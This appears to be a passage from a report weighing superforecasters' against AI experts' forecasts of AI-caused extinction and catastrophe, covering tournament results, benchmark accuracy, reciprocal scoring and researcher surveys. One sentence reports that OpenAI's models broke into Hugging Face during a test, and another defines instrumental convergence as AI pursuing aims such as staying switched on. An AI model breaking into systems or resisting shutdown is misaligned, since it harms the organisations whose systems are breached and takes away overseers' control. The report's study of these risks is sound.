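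Other answers also suggest a disagreement about timing. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned. The sceptics thus expected a gap of roughly 350 years between AI surpassing people at nearly every kind of mental work and AI becoming the main force shaping the future. Some of them argued that AI would also need great physical capabilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. FRI says it needs more research to explain the gap. This gap is probably the weakest part of the sceptics' stated position, because so much of their low forecast for this century depends on it.

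The XPT's exit survey gives some independent evidence that timing matters. Hadshar reports participants' estimates of the probability of extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly.

| Median forecast of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
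| By 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The ratio falls from about 9 to 6 when everyone assumes AGI by 2070, and to 2.3 when they also look a century further ahead. These figures only partly support the conclusion that much of the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive and how quickly things will go wrong afterwards.

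The first row comes from the tournament, which asked only about extinction caused by AI. The other two come from the survey, which asked about "human extinction" without naming a cause. A forecaster who read the survey question literally would have included nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause by 2100, with no assumption about AGI, were 1% and 6%, the same as in the second row. This may be a coincidence, because the groups of respondents differ, but the fall from 9 to 6 could come entirely from the change in the question.

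The fall in the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters', from 6 to 2.3, is more trustworthy because the question, condition and respondents were the same and only the date changed. Moving the date from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' median but raised the experts' by only a sixth. The pattern was the same when the question replaced AGI with "transformative AI", meaning a year in which the world economy grew at least 15% beyond its previous peak. The superforecasters' median for extinction then rose from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, and the experts' rose from 3% to 5%.

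These results are tentative, because only 23 AI experts answered the conditional questions and the ratios compare medians, which may come from a different person in each row. But together with the 2023 study, they make it likely that many superforecasters regard advanced AI as dangerous and expect the danger to come mostly after 2100.

### Different ideas of what counts as evidence

FRI's last explanation was that the two sides had different worldviews. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make the rapid extinction of a species as widespread and resourceful as humans unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one appeared. On most continents, large mammals often died out after humans arrived, so these participants thought the outlook for humans would be grim once AI became much more capable than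 people. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future.

This explanation fits FRI's other findings, but it is the least tested of the four because it rests on reading what people wrote. One reader of FRI's summary asked whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments in general or only when the subject is AI, which might be special pleading. Another thought the difference might have nothing to do with anyone's taste in arguments, because people who predict a break with history need theory to explain why the future will be different, while the other side can point to the past. FRI didn't measure how its participants reason about other subjects, so it can't choose between these readings.

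The disagreement could have been reasonable if people started with different priors, the beliefs they held before seeing the evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises Robert Aumann's well-known proof that two perfectly rational people with the same priors cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's probability and both know that they know it. The XPT met some of these conditions, because participants saw one another's forecasts, but philosophers have doubted that real people have identical priors. If one person starts from slow historical change and another from the fate of the large mammals, they can both reason well, share everything they know and still finish with different figures.

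### Bias, tiredness and loyalty

In their journal paper, Karger and colleagues favor the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. They say the failure to converge is less puzzling on this account than if participants were carefully sifting the evidence about a distant future.

Their evidence is that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The first finding could also reflect honest belief, since someone who thinks dangerous AI is a few decades away has no reason to expect anything unusual in the next two years. The second is harder to dismiss, because the XPT rewarded people for predicting others' forecasts correctly, so the error counted against them. It suggests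 that they found their own arguments more obviously convincing than other people did.

The same mechanism could equally keep a superforecaster's figure low. McCluskey found that many of his fellow superforecasters saw AI as another overhyped technology, and anyone with that view can cite seventy-five years of failed predictions to support it. Such a bias would explain why both groups kept their estimates, but it gives an official no reason to prefer either group's.

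Some participants also thought low engagement was part of the reason. One recalled that participants had already been working for months when the superforecasters and experts met, and that the organisers no longer required them to post in the discussions. Another admitted engaging less than intended as the work dragged on and motivation faded. McCluskey thought that the 59 questions spread people's attention too thinly, and that the useful discussion was mostly over after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months.

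The written format frustrated some participants. One had often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't remember doing so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls throughout. Another wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness", and thought biases on both sides were a more important cause than tiredness. But an expert who commented on McCluskey's account believed he had persuaded quite a few people to raise their estimates by offering considerations they hadn't thought of and clearing up misreadings of the questions, though he conceded that this made little difference overall.

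The 2023 study allows a rough test of these complaints. FRI paid people by the hour, kept them to one subject, gave them moderators and had them talk by video. The gap barely narrowed, so tiredness and poor software can't have been the main obstacle in 2022. The test is only rough because FRI had picked people with unusually firm disagreements, who may be the hardest to persuade. Loyalty may also still have had an effect, because the study put everybody into one of two opposed camps from the first day.

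Scholars who try this method on other subjects seldom convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, found that they usually came away with a better understanding of the problem but no clear winner. About 34% of the scholars reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The survey covered only scholars who had completed their projects, so the true success rate is probably lower. Scientists can often settle part of a dispute by running an experiment together. The participants in FRI's study had no comparable experiment to run, and most of the questions they wrote will not have answers before 2030.

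### What another panel would probably produce

An official body that convenes its own panel of superforecasters and AI experts should expect discussion to change their estimates little. FRI has tried a large tournament with prizes and a small, closely moderated study. After the discussions in the small study, the median sceptic's forecast was still less than a hundredth of the median concerned participant's. The panel's conclusion will therefore depend far more on who its members are than on how well they discuss the question. If the members do agree on one figure, the body should ask whether they disagreed to begin with, and whether they persuaded one another or compromised.

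A panel could still produce something useful. FRI's participants learned to state each other's positions and discovered that much of their dispute was about timing, which can't be seen from the two headline medians. They also recorded forecasts that can be checked later. The median sceptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%, so a yes by the end of 2030 would be strong evidence that the concerned group had understood the near future of AI better, even if the sceptics raised their estimate of the risk only to 1%. A no would be much weaker evidence for the sceptics, because the concerned group also thought a no was likely.

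## Which group has been more accurate so far

Most of the 2023 cruxes will stay open until 2030, but the tournament also asked about the near future, and the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known by mid-2025. FRI published its scoring of the forecasts on those 38 questions in September 2025. This is the most direct comparison available of the two groups' records, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions in the same months.

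### The 38 resolved questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate on questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a bell curve, that is roughly equivalent to moving up seven places from the middle of a ranking of 100 people. Educated members of the public, whom FRI also tested, did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

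Neither group's record is impressive, however. FRI also scored two mechanical rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue, and individual forecasters did not beat either. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

The many questions about unlikely disasters may also help explain the tie. If nearly everyone thinks a disaster is unlikely and it does not occur, nearly everyone scores well, so the question does little to separate skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. IARPA had avoided such questions in its own tournaments. The tie is therefore only weak evidence that the two groups are equally good at hard questions.

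Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than the choice of group did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, and this improvement was more than five times the widest gap between groups. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend. An official with questions like these should care more about having many forecasters than about which kind they are. This may not hold for extinction, because taking a median removes the errors that individuals make separately but leaves any error that most of them share.

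### Four surprises about AI

The two groups tied overall, but their accuracy differed clearly on AI. FRI compared their forecasts with results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The tests were MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which measures understanding of long passages. The table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to each actual outcome.

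| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four outcomes, but both groups did poorly. If we treat each outcome as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is about 1.17 and the superforecasters' is about 1.64, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). An uninformed forecast of 50% every time would have scored 0.5, better than either group.

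*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had already found the same pattern in forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, and the true scores on tests such as MATH fell far into the upper tail of their forecasts. The XPT's participants could have known about the early part of this record, and the team summaries mention that recent progress had been faster than predicted, but as a group they still did not correct for it enough.

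Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so, which is a reason for caution before crediting the experts with a better understanding of AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

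In both fields, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate on AI, which advanced very fast, and the superforecasters were more accurate on green technology, which advanced slowly. Specialists may generally expect more to happen in their own subject. If so, the experts did better on AI mainly because a lot happened in AI. But the AI and climate experts were different people, so the AI experts may still have had real insight. Four AI questions and two climate questions are too few to tell.

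### From benchmarks to extinction

If the office starts by trusting both groups equally, it can use the AI results to adjust that trust. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one group gave to what happened divided by the probability the other group gave. The last column of the table lists these ratios. The MATH result, for example, should multiply the office's odds in favour of the experts by 2.3.

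If the four outcomes were independent, so that knowing one gave no information about the others, the office could multiply the ratios to get about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). The chance of all four outcomes occurring would then be about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

But the outcomes were not independent. Progress in large language models probably drove all four, so a forecaster who underestimated that progress would have been wrong four times for the same reason. If the office instead treated the four as one question and compared the averages, 24.6% and 9.7%, the odds would be about 2.5 to 1. The right answer is between that figure and the one that assumes independence. For example, if the four questions contained about as much information as two independent ones, the odds would be about 8 to 1.

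The office could then use the odds as weights for the extinction forecasts. At 2.5 to 1, the experts get about 72% of the weight and the superforecasters 28%:

0.72 × 3% + 0.28 × 0.38% ≈ 2.3%

At odds of 65 to 1, the experts get 98.5% of the weight and the combined estimate is almost 3%. Before this evidence, with equal weights, it was 1.69%.

The starting point matters as much as the evidence. An office that initially placed 90% of its trust in the superforecasters, because of their record on other subjects, would start with a risk estimate of 0.64%. The same four results would raise that estimate to between about 1% and 2.7%, depending on how independent the office thought the questions were.

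All of these calculations assume that whoever was more accurate about AI benchmarks is also more likely to be right about extinction, and the arithmetic can't justify that assumption. Benchmark results are mainly evidence about when very capable AI will arrive. They provide little evidence about whether people could keep control of such systems, or how hard it would be to kill everyone on remote islands.

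A superforecaster who underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks has a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but not necessarily to adopt the experts' view of what happens next. In the exit survey, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1% even when assuming AGI by 2070, so a typical superforecaster could accept that AI is progressing faster than expected and still give a figure a third of the experts' 3%.

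The tournament's data don't support the assumption either. FRI divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

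This result removes a common argument for the low figure, that good forecasters can tell the alarm about AI is exaggerated. But it doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. The accuracy scores come from a few dozen questions on which most participants did about equally well, so they reflect a good deal of luck, which would hide a real correlation if one existed. The scores also seem to combine all the subjects, so they don't show whether the people who were best at forecasting AI held a distinctive view of the risk.

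An official who thinks skill might carry over can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose, for illustration, there is a one in four chance that the benchmark results are a good guide to whom to trust on extinction, and a three in four chance that they are uninformative and the weights should stay equal. The weighted average is then between 1.8% and 2.0%, only slightly above the office's starting figure of 1.69%. To rely heavily on the benchmark record, an office would have to defend a chance much higher than one in four.

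Questions that resolve in 2030 will be slightly more relevant to extinction risk. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superhuman AI, will by then affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and the experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1; if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Even this question is about when AGI will arrive, though, rather than whether it will cause extinction, and the answer depends on one man's judgement.

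### Scoring people on what others will say

The XPT relied on reciprocal scoring for its questions about 2100. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes how the method is meant to work. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into independent groups, and asks each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who believes the others are able and trying hard will think their answer is probably near the truth. Her best guess at their answer is then also her best guess at the truth, so she has a reason to do the research.

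Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another may all settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, so the group could stay at any of the three. Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that Anna always works hard, that the others know somebody does, and that they all expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer.

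The XPT fits the last of these assumptions poorly, because the two groups' medians were still far apart after months of work. A participant could not reasonably expect that anyone who thought hard enough would arrive at her figure.

The paper's mathematical model shows what the method needs in order to work. Each forecaster receives a piece of information, or signal, s, which is right on average but contains some error. She submits a forecast f, and her satisfaction is

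−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − C

Here θ is the truth, m is the average of everyone's forecasts, and C is how burdensome her effort is. α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for agreeing with others. Her best forecast is an average of what she expects the truth to be and what she expects the others to say, weighted by α and π. Her signal, s, is her best evidence about each, so both expectations equal s and she reports s. A bigger prize makes her work harder for a better signal without giving her a reason to lie.

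The conclusion depends on the signals being right on average. If everyone has read the same misleading material, so that all the signals are too high by the same amount, each forecaster will still report her signal, the forecasts will still agree, and everyone will still collect the prize. Reciprocal scoring therefore gives people a reason to work, but it can't reveal or correct an error they all share. On AI extinction, each side suspects the other of such an error.

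Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people, recruited online, to forecast COVID-19 figures, the weather, share prices and oil prices for 30 June. They told one randomly chosen group that the five most accurate people would win $100 each. They offered a second group the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A third group could win the money only by lottery, so accuracy did not affect their chances.

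On the study's main measure, where lower scores are better, the median score was −0.53 among people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 among people rewarded for matching the superforecasters, and −0.34 in the lottery group. People rewarded for matching the superforecasters were therefore about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, though they did slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's full range of estimates. The superforecasters scored −0.87 on the main measure, better than all three groups.

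The experiment is well designed, and it shows that reciprocal scoring can make people put effort into their forecasts. But its questions resolved in less than four weeks, and the people whose forecasts participants had to predict turned out to be accurate. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 cover a much longer period, and it is not known whether the people being predicted would be accurate.

### What the best predictors of other people thought

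In the XPT, participants gave their own estimates separately, so the score measured only how well they understood one another. Hadshar compares the top fifth of scorers in each group with the whole group.

| Median forecast by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top-fifth superforecasters (16) | All AI experts | Top-fifth AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
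| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

In both groups, the people with the best reciprocal scores thought the risk was lower than their colleagues did. Among these top scorers, the gap between superforecasters and experts narrows from eightfold to less than threefold on extinction, and from nearly sixfold to 1.6-fold on catastrophe. If good reciprocal scores indicate good judgement about the future, the office should prefer a figure of 0.1% or 0.2% to anything between 0.38% and 3%. Hadshar finds that premise plausible and says there is evidence that good scorers are also more accurate over short periods, but cautions that the link to long-range accuracy is unproven.

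Superforecasters as a whole scored better than experts because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what the experts would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, and Hadshar acknowledges that this familiarity could explain the whole difference. Their higher score may therefore not reflect better knowledge of AI.

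The better scorers within each group gave lower estimates, which familiarity can't explain. A likely reason is that people tend to assume others think much as they do. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% and expects others to give similar estimates will overestimate both groups' forecasts, while someone who puts it at 0.5% will be fairly close for both. Karger and colleagues found such overestimates among the participants most worried about AI, which fits this explanation. If so, people with high estimates would score badly whether or not they were right about the risk.

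That is probably not the full explanation, because the top superforecasters' own median was less than a quarter of their group's. At least some of them must have realised that their colleagues would give higher figures than their own. They may have been more perceptive, and that may also make them better judges of the danger, but they could have understood what others believed and still been wrong about AI.

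The top experts' median of 0.24% also depends heavily on who was in the group. There were only five of them, so the median is one person's estimate. Replacing two of the five with experts who gave higher figures could have made it several times as large.

### Accuracy over ten and twenty-five years

Evidence of how accurate distant forecasts have been would be the most useful, but there is very little. Open Philanthropy notes in a review of past long-range forecasting that predictions were often too vague to judge later. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if, for example, a government agency has stopped collecting the relevant statistics.

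The closest thing to a proper test is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The outcomes of the last forecasts were not known until 2022. The study counts forecasters as specialists if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and regarded the topic as central to their professional identity, and as generalists otherwise.

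Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting border changes. Everyone's accuracy fell as the forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster for border changes. Expertise can therefore help over 25 years, but whether it does seems to depend on the subject. In both subjects, a well-informed person could also identify the likely candidates in advance. In 1997, for example, North Korea was plainly a greater proliferation risk than Iceland.

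The researchers also checked how different events would have changed the scores. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, as many of them had feared, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. Even a 25-year record covers only one course of history, and a single event could have changed which group seemed to understand the world better.

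Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study's samples were small, its measure of expertise was crude, its probability scale was flawed, and its forecasters were in a hurry. The researchers had not expected to find any skill in forecasts that far ahead and had added the long-range questions almost as an afterthought.

A more basic limitation for choosing between the XPT's groups is that the generalists in the study of 25-year forecasts were not superforecasters, a category too new for anyone in it to have a 25-year record. By design, the study also excluded anything that changed in fewer than about 5% of cases over 25 years, which rules out anything as rare as human extinction.

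Nassim Taleb and others have dismissed superforecasting as useless for extreme events. In their reply, *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They add that nobody knows how rare an event must be before this happens, because nobody has tested superforecasters on such events.

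Some illustrative figures in their paper help show why such a test would be hard. A superforecaster who raises the alarm often enough to catch half of the events that happen will also raise it for 16% of those that don't. An ordinary forecaster who catches half will raise it for 31% of those that don't. If half of all the possible events happen, the superforecaster's alarms are right about 76% of the time and the ordinary forecaster's about 62%. If only one in a hundred happens, those rates fall to about 3% and 1.6%. The superforecaster's alarms are still nearly twice as likely to be right, but almost all of them are false, and it would take a very long record to tell her apart from someone less skilled. This assumes that she is as skilled at forecasting rare events as common ones, which is the point in doubt.

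*Improving judgments of existential risk*, written by the designers of the XPT's reciprocal scoring, does not claim to have solved this problem. It argues that the method would be worth using even if the gains were modest and reached only one to five years ahead. Such gains would help spot early warnings, but they would not show which group's figure for 2100 deserves more trust.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

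In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower progress in AI than the experts did, and their forecasts of benchmark results were less accurate as a result. By 2026 this difference in expectations had largely disappeared, according to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the American public, which began in 2025. LEAP also covers the risks of AI, but only its forecasts of progress can be checked soon.

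One LEAP question uses the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technologies' effects on society, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers the same people gave in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. The experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months.

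The superforecasters now expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did. Under FRI's demanding definition, AI must outperform very good professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happened, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Three years is a trivial difference at that distance, but few people in 2022 would have predicted that the superforecasters would give the earlier date.

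LEAP also covered METR's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with an 80% success rate. Respondents forecast how long this horizon would be at the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
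|---|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the horizon reaches 8 hours | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The horizon had already passed the public's median forecast for the whole year and risen at least four-fifths of the way to the level that superforecasters and experts expected by December. This suggests that superforecasters and experts were both still underestimating AI, though it doesn't yet prove either group wrong, because the horizon could have stayed where it was for the rest of the year. Their medians were six minutes apart, so the outcome can hardly favour one group over the other. Some people in these groups may have answered after METR's announcement.

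The forecasts for eight hours differ more. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to 8 hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, and the horizon had just doubled in a single step. The median expert's answers imply that the horizon would more than double in the last eight months of 2026, then take another three or four years to slightly more than double again. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown. Different people may have given the median answers to the two questions, so neither group necessarily had in mind the path its medians imply. But unless progress slows sharply, the superforecasters' date will be closer, which would reverse the 2022 result.

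Others who follow the field closely have also had trouble keeping up with its progress. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported in early March that the same writer's mid-January forecast of METR's horizon at a 50% success rate was clearly too conservative. Another of the January predictions, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, also seemed to have failed, but a closer look showed that the case was ambiguous. Even a one-year forecast can be hard to score if its wording is imprecise.

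Group medians also hide variation within each group. An earlier LEAP survey asked how well AI would do by 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median forecasts were low, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60%. If AI reaches that score, those superforecasters will have been more accurate than the typical expert, and their views on risk may be more interesting than either group's median.

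The benchmark odds of between 2.5 to 1 and 65 to 1 apply to forecasts that superforecasters and experts made in 2022. They give an official reason to doubt the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, which came from people who then expected slow progress, but not to discount a new estimate from superforecasters who now expect AI to advance at least as fast as the experts do.

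## How the figures depend on who is asked and how

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists in LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, estimated the probability of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI. This was defined as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The XPT's questions about AI catastrophe used almost the same definition, so an official can compare the two sets of answers, though neither is about extinction.

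The 2026 medians below come from a Bloomberg article, as reported by the Greek news site Insider.gr (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the same figures for the experts.

| AI catastrophe, median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
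| Ratio in 2026 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Ratio in the 2022 tournament | 35 | 7 | 6 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters was narrower in 2026 than in 2022 for all three dates. For 2100, nearly all of the narrowing comes from the experts, whose median was 12% in the XPT and 5% in LEAP, while the superforecasters' median hardly changed (2.13% and 2.4%). For 2030, it comes from the superforecasters, whose figure was ten times as high as in 2022, even though the catastrophe would have to happen within four and a half years instead of eight.

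FRI asked different experts in the XPT and LEAP, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that AI experts became less worried. The XPT's AI figures came from about 30 specialists, many of whom already worked on catastrophic risk. LEAP has a much broader panel. In its second wave, in August and September 2025, 277 experts answered, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) divides the experts into 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. If the ninth wave had a similar panel, its expert medians come from about nine times as many people as the XPT's, but about a fifth of them are economists. FRI's chief executive has said he was surprised by how few experts in industry and policy predict the kind of transformation AI safety researchers commonly discuss.

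### Where the groups agree

FRI also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% probability, slightly higher than the median expert's 62%, while the public's median was 35%. The expert and superforecaster medians both implied an even chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035.

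The two groups therefore agree that AI will probably do serious harm, but disagree about how likely the harm is to become enormous. Dividing each group's 2050 figure for catastrophe by its figure for the smaller event gives about 3% for the experts and just over 1% for the superforecasters. In the XPT, the groups were also further apart on extinction than on catastrophe.

Superforecasters and experts also largely agree about biological risk from AI. FRI's chief executive has described them as "relatively aligned" on how much AI adds to the dangers of biological weapons and cyberattacks. FRI has done some of this work privately, so outsiders cannot check all of it. But it fits the XPT's forecasts for pathogens that kill more than 1% of people, where the experts' medians were only two to three times the superforecasters'. Forecasters can break a question about an engineered epidemic into parts,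 such as how many people could make the pathogen and how much a chatbot would help them. Some of those parts can be measured, which may be why the two groups' estimates are closer.

### How much one assumption changes an expert's answer

FRI asked the LEAP experts for separate forecasts assuming slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The figures for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%.

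The assumed pace of AI progress over the next few years changed the typical expert's estimate for the century fivefold, which is more than twice the difference between experts and superforecasters. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress was rapid, and roughly 30% if it was slow. The experts' 5% estimate therefore depends heavily on how far they expect AI to advance by 2030, something experts have often misjudged.

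In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put similar questions to four AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Their median answers were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, higher than either human group's. FRI suggests that such forecasts deserve some attention because one model matched superforecasters on FRI's benchmark in July. The benchmark can score a forecast only once the outcome is known, so, like the superforecasters' records, it cannot show accuracy over decades. The models' answers for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models answered three months after the LEAP panel. In between, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and that news may explain some of the difference between the models' answers and the panel's.

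### Surveys of AI researchers

Other researchers have surveyed far more AI specialists than FRI has, but asked little work of them. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, which writes to thousands of people who have published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that about 40% of respondents to one edition put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%.

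A later survey of researchers, from December 2024, is probably the edition that AI Impacts published in September 2026. Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives its results for extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of the researchers put the probability at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The median is more than three times the 3% from the XPT's AI experts, but it covers a broader outcome, since people could survive and still lose all say over their future.

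The spread of the researchers' estimates is more informative than the median. The estimate at the 75th percentile is 25 times the estimate at the 25th, while the XPT's two groups differed by a factor of eight. The gap within one profession is therefore three times as large as the gap between the two groups, which makes it hard to say what "the experts" think. Hanania concludes that a non-expert can learn little from such a divided field except that it is divided.

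Only about 17% of the researchers whom AI Impacts approached for its 2022 survey replied. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it, which would push the median up. Some of the best-informed people may have been too busy to reply, or their employers may have discouraged it. Nobody has measured the views of those who did not reply, so the size and direction of the bias are unknown.

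Severin Field's survey, which found that the least concerned specialists were the least familiar with safety concepts, had the same problem. He wrote to 1,090 people and 111 answered, about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. He asked how well they knew various terms and how far they agreed with statements about AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

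*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 63% of the specialists had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. This idea is one of the main steps in the usual argument for extinction risk, so most of these specialists cannot have considered that argument in its standard form and rejected it. They might still have good reasons for thinking the risk small. The most concerned participants, in turn, knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

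Field's results also suggest how much a panel's make-up matters. On the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, answers averaged 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. A panel of academics alone would lean slightly towards agreeing, while one split equally between academics and safety researchers would average about 2.4 and disagree. These averages are rough because the survey included only about ten safety researchers, but the gap between them and the other two groups is large. LEAP, by contrast, found almost no difference between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in its first three waves, but its questions were about AI's progress and safety researchers were not a separate group. An official choosing a panel should therefore probably care more about how many members work on safety than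 about the balance of academic disciplines.

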